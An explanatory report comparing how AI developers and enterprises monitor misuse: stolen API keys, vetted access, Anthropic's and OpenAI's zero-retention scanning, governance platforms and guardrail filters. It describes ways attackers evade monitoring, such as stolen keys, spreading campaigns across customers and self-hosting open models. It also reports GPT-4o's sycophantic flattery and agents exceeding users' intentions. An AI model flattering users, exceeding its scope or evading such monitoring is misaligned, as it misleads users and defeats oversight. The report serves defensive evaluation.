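Attackers can use other people's accounts. A customer's software identifies itself to the developer with a secret code called an API key, and Anthropic found criminals stealing these keys from its customers and using them to run attacks. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. To the developer, such traffic appears to come from the key's owner. The owner may be better placed to notice the misuse, because it knows how much its software should be doing. If the bank's refund agent appeared to make ten times its usual number of requests one Sunday night, the bank could check its records and cancel the key.

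Attackers can also spread their work across several developers' models. The activist used agents to check findings from different AI models, and a Russian-speaking criminal group stole one AI vendor's keys for several developers. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for romance scams and influence operations, some of which used ChatGPT alongside other tools. Each developer has only part of the evidence, which may look harmless on its own. Anthropic shares what it learns with authorities and other companies when it thinks this is appropriate, but it can share only the cases it has noticed.

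Developers of openly downloadable models have no traffic to classify and no accounts to close. A cloud host that runs such a model for customers can still check for abuse, but an attacker can avoid those checks by renting a server and installing the model on it.

This is also one reason Anthropic tries to stop distillation. The company worries that a competitor could copy much of Claude's ability into another model and release it without the safeguards.

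### Vetted access for security and biology work

Strict classifiers also hinder defenders. A bank's security staff look for the same weaknesses an attacker would, and their requests can look identical. The developer can't tell the two groups apart from the text alone, so it tries to establish who is asking.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. In June the group received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to let more security organisations apply for access, in consultation with the US government. It also planned a programme to give a small number of biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

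Individual security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser limits on defensive work, according to OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*. OpenAI similarly reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Vetted access depends on knowing who the user is, which is hard to establish quickly or for many people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July.

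Attackers also target approved users. Anthropic describes groups that try to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and vetted-access programmes. The Russian-speaking group that stole the vendor's keys attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed to reach its goal, a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

A respectable background also proves little. One of the students in the fifty-organisation operation had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another. On paper, the student might have looked like the sort of person these programmes are for.

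## Monitoring for misuse without holding customers' data

A developer can link suspicious requests made weeks apart only if somebody has stored the earlier ones. Many business customers have asked that their requests not be stored. Under zero data retention, the developer checks each prompt and reply as they pass through, then discards both.

Customers object to storage mostly because the data includes information about other people, such as a bank's account holders, a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients, who didn't choose the AI supplier. Customers told Anthropic that each time they give data to another supplier, they have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and an AI company's reviewers lack the training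 and clearance that the customers' own staff have.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a supplier process personal data under a suitable contract, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the objection when it reports that storage of this kind violates the law. But negotiating such contracts takes time, and a customer's own rules may forbid the storage anyway.

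### The thirty-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of everything customers send to and receive from its most capable models, including Fable 5. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which now had to turn on storage wherever they wanted to use the new models. Nothing changed for consumers or most businesses, whose conversations Anthropic already kept for a time. Anthropic says it deletes the records after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

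The hypothetical bank could have kept its refund agent on an older Claude model, whose terms stayed the same. But it would have lost access to the newest models, which its security staff and programmers would probably have wanted most.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called storing the data essential but wrote that requiring it could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

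### Two alternatives in two weeks

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had come with a requirement to let the supplier keep sensitive content.

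Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. More than 100 customers had helped with the design, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, to which the security chiefs of the largest US banks belong. Help Net Security fairly described this as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers, which is little evidence of what smaller companies need.

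The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention for about twelve weeks, until a public beta opened on 23 November. During that time, it didn't have the stored records it had just called essential for those customers. Either Anthropic thought these companies posed little risk over that period, or it was more worried about losing them than about the risk.

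### A request under Anthropic's system

Suppose the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic for its general assistant. The bank first sets up storage in its own account with Amazon or Google and chooses the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. When an employee sends a request, the usual classifiers check it in real time and the model replies. The system then writes an encrypted record to the bank's storage and deletes its temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's technical documentation, reports that the record can include the prompt, the reply and the model's reasoning, which is the working text it writes before answering.

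Anthropic's software later scans these records for misuse and stolen credentials, but it is unclear how often. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports, citing Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, that there will be "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. In September Anthropic described a rolling window but did not give its length. Help Net Security pointed out that the length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spreading requests out.

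If the bank stores data for only the required 30 days, the scans can't connect two requests made six weeks apart. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has argued for storage over a "meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days. The known cases of stolen keys lasted up to a month, so they would roughly fit within 30 days.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged conversations, but no prompts or replies. The bank can collect it from its storage or feed it into the software its security team already uses to gather alerts. The team then investigates and reports back to Anthropic, within seven calendar days for customers on Anthropic's own platform.

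Abdullahi writes that the customer's team reviews the flagged conversations, but Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. If both are right, the bank may have to investigate by looking up the identification numbers in its own application's logs. The bank would be wise to check before the first alert arrives that those logs exist and that the numbers match.

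The beta also doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or the session data of agents that Anthropic hosts, so it would only partly cover a refund agent that the bank built on Anthropic's hosted agent service. Abdullahi adds that it excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US law on health information. Hospitals have some of the strongest reasons to want the system, but those that need such workspaces can't use it there for now.

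### How OpenAI's version differs

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' requests, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. For those customers, Private Safety Processing adds the ability to look across conversations.

OpenAI offers two versions. With zero data retention, the customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse it there. With the other, which OpenAI now calls Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form. In August the company said that the customer would control the keys and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them.

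The later documentation is more cautious. OpenAI describes the stored content as encrypted and excluded from human review "unless required by applicable law", but its description of this version doesn't mention who holds the keys. A promise not to read the content is weaker protection than making it unreadable to staff. For more on Private Retention, the documentation refers customers to an appendix of a technical white paper that OpenAI had promised for September. A bank considering this version should make sure its contract specifies who holds the keys.

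The documentation also lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. The content then goes into Private Retention. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose what it calls Safety Retention, under which its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. If a bank has promised its account holders that no AI company keeps their messages, OpenAI's later decisions could break that promise.

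When OpenAI's system finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose to send OpenAI the relevant content. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms. The appeal process leaves much of that work to the customer, which may have to reveal confidential material to prove it was harmless.

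| | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | OpenAI: Private Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage in November 2026 | Public beta for eligible customers | In OpenAI's documentation, for approved customers | In OpenAI's documentation; OpenAI can impose it |
| Where the content is | Customer's own cloud account | Infrastructure the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
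| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer controls the storage | Customer, according to the August preview; later description silent |
| What scans it | Anthropic's software, which the cloud host runs on Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| How often | "Occasional 15-minute scans" | No schedule in the preview or the documentation | No schedule in the preview or the documentation |
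| What the developer learns | That there is an alert, without the conversations | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who investigates | Customer, which reports back | Customer, if it wants to contest OpenAI's decision | Customer, if it wants to contest OpenAI's decision |

According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its models process them. Neither system in the table does that, because the model and the scanning software both have to work on readable text at some point.

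### Whether Anthropic sees the alerts

Accounts differ on what Anthropic sees when a conversation is flagged. In September, Anthropic said that flags would go directly to the customer and that its employees would not need to review them. Help Net Security concluded that nobody at Anthropic would read the flags. When the beta opened in November, Turow told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert but would have no access to the related data. Abdullahi likewise reports that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata, which describes the alert but does not include the text of the conversations.

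The November accounts are more reliable, since they describe the system as released and one comes from the person in charge of it. They are also consistent with the September announcement, which promised only that Anthropic's staff wouldn't review customers' content. So Anthropic learns that its software has flagged something at the bank. Neither Metz nor Abdullahi lists exactly which details Anthropic receives. Even if it received the entire Safety Case, it would learn the kind of harm and the case's status, but nothing anyone had written.

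What Anthropic receives is less clear if the bank buys Claude through Amazon or Google. Help Net Security reports that on those services the cloud host operates the safeguards and the entire data flow stays in the host's environment. Turow's statement didn't distinguish these purchases from direct ones. The bank should ask, because its compliance department will want to know in advance whether the developer would be told that an employee may be building malware.

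### What "zero" means

Metz reports that customers using Fable and Mythos models still have to keep their prompts and replies for 30 days, but can now keep them in their own cloud accounts. The Stack reported in September that customers would store data under their own retention policies, which sounds as though they could choose a shorter period, but Metz's later report gives 30 days as the minimum. "Zero retention" therefore refers to what the supplier keeps, and Exame also notes that records still exist.

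This may disappoint some customers. A law firm might have chosen zero data retention because it wanted no copy of certain drafts to exist anywhere. Under Anthropic's system, the firm holds a month of them in one place, along with the model's reasoning, and has to protect them. Thieves could steal these records, and the other side in a lawsuit could ask for them. The change is smaller for the bank, which probably keeps its agent's conversations anyway in case of complaints.

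A supplier may also keep some data under a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI scans images that customers upload, and if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for a person to check, whatever the customer's retention terms. US law requires developers to report such material. OpenAI's hosted agents, uploaded files and batch jobs also store content and don't qualify for zero retention. For some requests, the machines that run the model may hold encrypted data computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours to answer similar requests faster.

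A company could sign up for zero retention and still have its data stored if it builds an agent on a hosted service that doesn't qualify. The contract wouldn't prevent this, so someone has to compare the features the company's programmers use with the supplier's list of qualifying ones, and do it again when either changes.

### When the cloud host runs the monitoring

Amazon sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS and through Bedrock. Verdict's *AWS introduces Claude Platform to global customers* explains that Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and processes the data outside AWS's security boundary. On Bedrock, AWS processes the data inside that boundary. Both services support Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and customers of either can keep the records in Amazon's storage. On Bedrock, Amazon runs both the model and the monitoring, as Google does for Claude on its cloud. Support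 for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

For a bank that already trusts Amazon with its systems, Bedrock is the simpler choice, since no new company handles account holders' data. But the bank then depends on Amazon to run the model, scan and store the records, and perhaps manage the encryption keys too. Anthropic says that neither its own staff nor the cloud host's can read the conversations. The bank can set the access rules and review the audit log, which is a real check, but Amazon's software produces that log.

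Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, makes a similar point about agents in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). She says that if one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work.

Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, covers confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the machine's operator, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software the machine is running. These may eventually give customers stronger technical proof of how their data is handled. A bank, for example, could check that only the approved scanner had read its records. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including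 appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because each new version of the scanner is a different program that someone has to approve.

### Who answers the alerts

Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, data reads and writes, and use of the encryption keys. Anthropic told Metz that it expects these fees to be "immaterial", which is plausible because text takes up little space. The larger cost is staff, as Help Net Security warned in September that a regulated firm would now need its own people to handle the alert queue.

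The workload depends on the false alarm rate, which neither company has published. Suppose the bank has 20,000 conversations a day and the scans wrongly flag one in 2,000. That makes ten false alarms a day, and with seven days to respond, the team could have seventy open at once. Most could come from the bank's security staff, who use the general assistant to study malware, and probably few from the refund agent.

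Abdullahi doesn't say what Anthropic does if nobody responds in time. Anthropic would know that an alert existed but couldn't open the conversations to judge it. It could drop the matter, or restrict the bank's access based only on the alert's category and the missed deadline. The bank is more directly exposed under OpenAI's system, because OpenAI decides on enforcement from its own signal and doesn't have to wait for the customer's view. An understaffed bank could lose a working agent over a false alarm that a clerk might have cleared in ten minutes.

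Seven days is also too long to stop an attack that may take only hours. The real-time classifiers, which keep running under both systems, still have to stop attacks in progress, and so does the bank, which can cancel a stolen key as soon as it sees the alert.

If an ordinary employee has used the general assistant to write password-stealing software, the bank should investigate, because it knows the person's job, can talk to their manager and can lock the account. The arrangement works less well if the employee is on the security team that receives the alerts, because they could close the case as an authorised test and Anthropic would have no way of checking. Under the June rule, one of Anthropic's reviewers could have opened the conversation. A storage administrator at the bank might also be able to delete the records or withdraw the key. The bank can reduce these risks cheaply by sending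 a copy of each alert to its internal auditors and keeping the audit log where the storage administrators can't change it.

If the company itself is behind the misuse, the alerts go to the wrong people. The developer's main protection is then its choice of customers, since Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who is eligible. Relying on this is probably safe enough with large banks, but it would be riskier if the developers extended the same terms to thousands of small firms they barely know.

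### What the scans can and can't find

The scans look for a narrow range of serious harm, such as attempts to build cyberweapons or biological weapons. According to Help Net Security's report on the beta, they can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. That covers the most dramatic scope violations, but an agent that refunds a year's worth of fees uses only the tools the bank gave it, so its requests wouldn't look like an attack.

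The developer may also find it harder to detect misuse that spans several customers. If the software scans each company's records separately, an attacker who spreads a campaign over twenty companies' stolen keys would produce at most twenty weak signals. Anthropic might still connect them through the metadata it receives, but only if each signal were strong enough to raise an alert. Press coverage cites a campaign against about fifty organisations as the reason for the beta, but that campaign ran on accounts that Anthropic could investigate and ban itself. The stolen-key cases are therefore better evidence for monitoring a bank.

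No one has published an independent measurement of either system's detection rate or false alarm rate. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* said in September that the effectiveness of Anthropic's system would have to be judged once it was running at larger scale. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried the system before the public beta, but in the endorsements Anthropic published with its September announcement, customers praise control over data and give no figures for misuse caught.

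The bank's security team could run a small test of its own. It would first get the developer's agreement, so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack. It could then split a few dozen harmless imitations of known campaigns across several sessions and employee accounts, and record how many led to an alert and how long each alert took to arrive.

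## What AI governance platforms do

Companies buy governance platforms to record how many AI systems they run, who approved each one and what that person checked before approving it. Model developers monitor for serious misuse, but none of them can give the bank's board this information about the bank's own systems. A platform consists mostly of forms, rules triggered by the answers, and a store for documents.

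The steps below come from four vendors' documentation, which shows how they intend their products to work. A company using one of these products may have set it up differently.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Records from connected systems, network traffic | A list of suspected AI systems | Software finds them, and a person chooses what enters the register |
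| Intake | Answers to a questionnaire | A description of the use | The business owner, sometimes starting from a model's draft |
| Risk scoring | The answers, plus estimates of likelihood and harm | A category, a list of risks and their scores | Rules produce the list, people make the estimates |
| Matching to requirements | Region, industry, type of use | The laws, standards and internal rules to meet | Rules propose, compliance staff confirm |
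| Approval | The plan for handling the risks | Approval, conditions or refusal | People |
| Evidence | Test reports, documents, data from other software | Proof attached to each requirement | A person judges whether it is good enough |
| Reassessment | A changed answer, a review date, a new finding | A reopened review | A rule or a person, once somebody has recorded the change |

### Discovery and the register

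The refund agent is easy to register because it began as an official project. Vendors use the term "shadow AI" for systems that staff build or use without approval. According to Holistic AI's *Shadow AI Discovery*, the company's software reads connected cloud accounts, code repositories and office programs, and groups related finds, so a model file, a settings file and a test script appear as one AI system. Holistic AI puts the number of sources it can connect to at more than 50 in one passage and more than 230 in another.

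Each item found is scored on four factors: whether outsiders use it, how sensitive its data is, how much damage a failure would do and how many files belong to it. A person reviews the list and can move an item into the register with one click. The file count is an odd measure of risk, because a single script that sends account holders' names to a chatbot could do more harm than an experiment spread over sixty files.

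Scanning code repositories finds what programmers build, but not the chatbots that other staff open in a browser. Microsoft finds those by analysing network traffic for connections to generative AI services. *Shadow AI Discovery* (Kadapatti, 2025) announced a product from Credo AI, an AI governance company, that works with a customer's existing security systems. The product was then in private preview. Neither method would detect a loan officer typing an applicant's details into a chatbot on his own phone.

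Each entry in Credo AI's register is a use case, meaning an application in a particular setting, and can include several models. If the bank's refund agent and general assistant run on the same model, they still have separate entries. This makes sense because a model that is harmless for drafting letters can lose people money when it decides on refunds.

### Intake answers and what they set off

The head of customer service, who wants the refund agent, fills in the intake questionnaire. In Credo AI's example, answering "yes" to a question about personal information adds a privacy alert, makes the privacy team a required reviewer, and lists a possible data leak as a risk, with a privacy review as the remedy. Rules can also combine answers, for example by setting the risk category to high if a system, like the refund agent, uses a large language model and deals with customers.

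Because these rules are fixed, a wrong answer on the form affects every later step. If the manager thinks "personal information" means names and addresses, she may answer "no" because the agent only looks up fees, and the privacy team won't hear about it. Credo AI has described an assistant that drafts the answers from project documents, cites a source for each and lets the user accept, change or reject them. This saves typing, but if someone wrote the project plan before the agent could read account records, the assistant could draft a wrong answer that accurately cites the outdated plan.

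Rules can also attach too many controls and risks. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, gives an example in *Assessment templates and risk assessment methodologies*. One "yes" to the question about personal data attaches 3 control objectives and 19 risks to the AI system. The risks include model poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data, and overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new cases. When the bank rents a model, both happen at the developer, where the bank can't check for them.

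If the bank had forty AI uses that involve personal data, this rule alone would create 760 risk entries. ServiceNow has an analyst review the list before the records become final, but someone facing 760 entries will probably start approving them without reading them closely. The company also tells customers that it supplies the content only for convenience and that they must check that it is accurate and up to date.

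### Risk categories and scores

Customers decide what counts as "high risk" on an AI governance platform. IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases* describes a person assigning the risk level according to the company's own policies. Credo AI lets each company define its own categories. ServiceNow's software can set the category from the intake answers, but it labels every system "To Be Determined" until the customer's administrators finish the set-up.

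Platforms also score individual risks. Inherent risk is the level before any precautions, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. ServiceNow calculates both from likelihood, impact and how well the controls work.

Suppose the bank rates likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. For the risk that the agent gives wrong answers about fees, an employee chooses 4 for likelihood and 3 for harm, for a score of 12. She thinks the bank's checks will stop half of the errors, so the residual score is 6. A colleague who rates the likelihood at 2 and agrees on everything else gets 3. The platform calculates both scores correctly but cannot determine which likelihood estimate is better.

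Testing the agent on settled fee disputes would be more useful to a manager than another opinion or a score of 6. If the agent gets 6 of 300 disputes wrong, its error rate is about 2%, and with 2,000 fee questions a month the bank should expect roughly 40 wrong answers.

### Matching the use to laws and standards

IBM's *Solution components in Governance console* describes a questionnaire that determines whether the EU's AI Act applies to a use and whether the use is prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. Credo AI's platform recommends "policy packs", sets of controls for a particular law or standard, based on the region, industry and type of AI. The refund agent would probably count as limited-risk in the EU. If the bank let it assess people's creditworthiness and raise their overdraft limits, it would probably become high-risk, but the platform would show this only after somebody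 revised the intake form.

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares ten commercial products by the features that vendors explicitly support. All ten have a register, nine assess risks and seven check compliance with rules. Some of the seven use a separate questionnaire for each regulation, so the same person may have to describe the refund agent several times. Others scan the software itself, so they can't check a system that hasn't been built yet. At least one entry in the comparison is wrong or outdated. It lists no supported regulations for IBM, but IBM's documentation describes the AI Act questionnaire.

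Yang and colleagues list laws and published standards by name, such as ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but no developer's usage policy. If the bank wants its platform to cover Anthropic's rules on high-risk uses, it will probably have to add them itself. This is feasible. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a reinsurance company that worked with Credo AI to turn its internal policies into policy packs, which replaced a collection of spreadsheets and Word documents.

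Yang and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with the text of several laws. It checks five policies in under two minutes for about $3. The rank correlation between its judgments and those of experts, where 1 means both rank the cases in the same order, was 0.76 for whether a legal provision was relevant and 0.63 for whether the AI system violated it. Between 87% and 94% of its ratings were within one point of the experts'.

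A correlation of 0.63 is good enough for a first sort, but not for concluding that the bank has complied with a law. The tool also judged people's descriptions of systems, so it couldn't detect when a system behaved differently from its description. The twelve practitioners who tried the tool took 28 minutes on average to write a description.

### Approval before the work is finished

In the process described in Credo AI's *Reviews Documentation*, reviewers can sign off on a use, ask for changes or reject it. The governance team then approves the use, approves it with a plan or cancels the review. Approval with a plan is the most common result, and it lets a project go forward on condition that staff put the agreed controls in place. The team can approve a use while requests for changes are still open. The refund agent could therefore pass its review before anyone had tested whether it respects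 the refund ceiling.

IBM's *Completing a risk assessment* describes a stricter process. A named owner reviews each risk, and the use can move to the next stage only when the owners have approved every risk or marked it as not applicable. The relevant departments then review the use.

Neither form stops an agent that is already running. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) compares 23 products using public evidence and argues that a register without enforcement is an incomplete control system. A product can list AI systems across a whole company but control only some of them. Some governance platforms now also offer live blocking, which works like the filters and agent controls that other vendors sell.

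### Evidence, and what happens when an answer changes

Staff attach evidence for each requirement. The bank might upload the results of the 300 disputes, the developer's system card and the privacy team's decision. Software can also supply evidence directly. Credo AI's *Knowledge Center* has instructions for this and documentation on Databricks and MLflow, which companies use to build and track models. An audit trail logs every action, and someone formally signs off that the requirements are complete.

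Even when the folder is complete, the reviewer still has to check whether its tests were adequate, such as whether the 300 disputes included enough complaints in broken English to show unequal treatment. Some proof may be impossible to produce. The reinsurer's case in the OECD's catalogue lists bias tests' need for protected demographic data as a shortcoming, and a bank may not have recorded where its account holders were born.

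When someone changes an intake answer, a governance platform can undo the actions the old answer triggered. According to Credo AI's late-2024 documentation, its software removes items such as reviewers, risks, policy packs and controls, unless someone has already started work on them. The documentation doesn't list the risk category among these items, so a customer should check it by hand. Credo AI also warned that editing the rules behind a questionnaire already in use could cause instability, and recommended creating a new questionnaire and applying it to the existing entries. It planned to fix this. Until then, older entries could have kept following the old rules after a customer changed them.

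### The market

Gartner, a research company that advises businesses on buying technology, published its first comparative rating of these products, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms*, in June 2026. It assesses 13 vendors on 13 capabilities. The vendors include specialists such as Credo AI, Holistic AI and Saidot as well as IBM, SAP and ServiceNow. The capabilities include discovery, risk scoring, evidence collection, approvals and ease of implementation. All 13 headings refer to features or convenience rather than results such as fewer wrong answers or fewer incidents.

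Vendors choose which of their ratings to advertise. Holistic AI reports that it scored highest of the 13 vendors for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5, so none reached 4. According to Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*, Gartner found more than 100 vendors marketing AI governance features, so the 13 are a small selection.

The market is still small. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) estimates spending of $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, or growth of about 19% a year. Prices vary widely. Yang and colleagues found that IBM's platform cost $36,000 a year for five use cases and 25 users, Collibra's cost $170,000 a year, and VerifyWise's cost $799 a month for five use cases and two sets of rules. Credo AI doesn't publish its prices.

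### Evidence on results

Gartner surveyed 360 organisations in 2025 and reported that those with a governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. Its announcement doesn't define high effectiveness. A company that can afford a platform probably also has a governance team and good lawyers, which could account for much of the difference. The figure doesn't measure how often the AI systems went wrong.

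Academic studies have mostly looked at a wider range of tools than governance platforms. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 tools for auditing AI, including checklists and code libraries, and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools. By their count, 184 of the tools helped with setting or managing standards and 116 with measuring performance, but only 43 with discovering harms and 2 with communicating results. Only 8% of the standards tools included any code or data. The collection ends in September 2023 and consists mainly of English-language tools, so it can't be used to rate today's platforms. But the products described above also do far more to organise requirements than to discover harms.

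The tests inside such tools may also be unsound. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, looked at tools from governments and international bodies. More than 38% of them (seven, based on VentureBeat's count of 18 tools) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures for assessing fairness or explaining a model's results that scholars have shown to be problematic. Kaye and Dixon worry that bad tools create false confidence. A platform could make this worse, because a doubtful measurement looks credible as a number next to a green tick.

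Two papers suggest that evidence is still scarce. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), on an agent built into a hospital's electronic records, calls empirical implementations of governance rare in medicine and offers its own case as evidence that continuous checking is feasible. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) identifies a lack of tests of whether a written specification, covering, for example, which actions people must never delegate, improves a capable agent's behaviour. Neither paper is about commercial platforms, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of failures before and after a company installed one.

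The bank could test its own review process with little effort by putting ten invented intake forms with hidden faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewers question. One form might describe an agent that reads medical letters but supposedly handles no personal data.

### What the platform adds to a developer's protection

A large bank might use Claude for refunds, an OpenAI model for the general assistant, a downloaded model for sorting documents and an older statistical model for credit scores. Each developer sees at most its own part. With a register, the bank can look up every use that depends on one supplier. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a company with a good register could have listed the affected systems in a few minutes, rather than finding them as they stopped working.

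Discovery software can also reveal staff use that no developer could connect to the bank. An employee who signs up for a chatbot with a private email address looks to the developer like any other private user.

The register also keeps the reasons for each decision. If an account holder's lawyer asks two years after launch why the agent could refuse refunds without a person checking, the bank could show who approved this, which risks they were told about and what conditions they set. The record can embarrass the bank if it shows that a manager approved the agent after someone raised the problem, which is a good reason for outsiders to want it.

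### What the developer hasn't disclosed

A platform contains only what people and connected systems put into it. IBM supplies separate questionnaires for identifying the risks of a new model, of a use, and of the two together. When the bank rents a model, its staff have to answer questions about the model from what the developer has published, which usually leaves out most details of the training data. The auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often found that companies omitted or only partly disclosed the origin of data, the version of the model or the reasons for a design.

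The forms have no good option for missing information. In IBM's procedure, the risk owner has to approve the model poisoning risk or mark it as not applicable before the refund agent can go forward. Neither answer fits a risk that only the developer can check. The bank should at least add a comment that it is relying on the developer, so that a later reader doesn't think the bank checked the risk itself.

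The recorded model name is sometimes incomplete too. If the bank registers an assistant that runs on Fable 5, some of its replies will come from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic passes flagged requests to the older model. An assessment of Fable 5 alone would miss those replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also change a model after the customer has assessed it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

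Suppose the bank had assessed ChatGPT as its general assistant that March. The register would have listed GPT-4o as the model, OpenAI as the supplier, and drafting and answering questions as the purpose. These entries would still have been correct after the update, and because no intake answer had changed, no rule would have reopened the review. Frontier notes more generally that substituting a model can change quality, cost and contractual exposure while the application's purpose stays the same.

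Meanwhile, if an employee who had already decided to reject a complaint had asked the assistant whether the rejection was fair, it would have been more likely than before to agree. The March approval was based on tests of a model that staff were no longer using. An annual review would have missed the whole episode, and a monthly one probably would have too.

OpenAI's own tests hadn't caught the problem either. According to the company's later account, results from its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company also admitted that it hadn't announced the change properly because it expected the effect to be subtle. Customers therefore couldn't have known about the testers' doubts or,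 at first, that there was anything new to test.

The bank could have noticed by repeating its own tests every week, but only if they included questions where the right answer was to disagree with the employee. Few companies would have thought to include such questions in March 2025.

The refund agent would have been safer, because companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface can ask for a dated version, which stays the same when ChatGPT changes. The interface also returns the model's name with each reply, so the bank's programmers could send that name to the governance platform and have any change reopen the assessment. But developers eventually withdraw dated versions, and the bank then has to test the replacement by a date the developer sets.

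## Filters that run outside the model

Most of a governance platform's work happens before or after a conversation. To stop a bad reply before it reaches an account holder, the bank needs a control that checks text during the conversation, usually a guardrail. A guardrail can check prompts, replies, and any document the application fetches for the model.

### From a text to a decision

Many guardrails are themselves small language models, trained to answer with one word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The software calculates a score from the probability the model gives each word. Suppose an account holder writes, "Someone cloned my card and emptied my account. How did they do it?" If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" a probability of 0.60, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or about 0.33.

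The software then compares the score with a threshold. The message passes if the threshold is 0.5, but if it is 0.3, the guardrail blocks the message and a person who has just lost her savings gets a preset refusal. The bank can also set the software to redact part of a text, or to pass the message and send a copy to staff.

A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also stops more harmless ones. Some makers build this choice into the labels. Qwen3Guard, a free filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. In *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the larger version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests when "controversial" counted as harmful, and 82.3% when it didn't.

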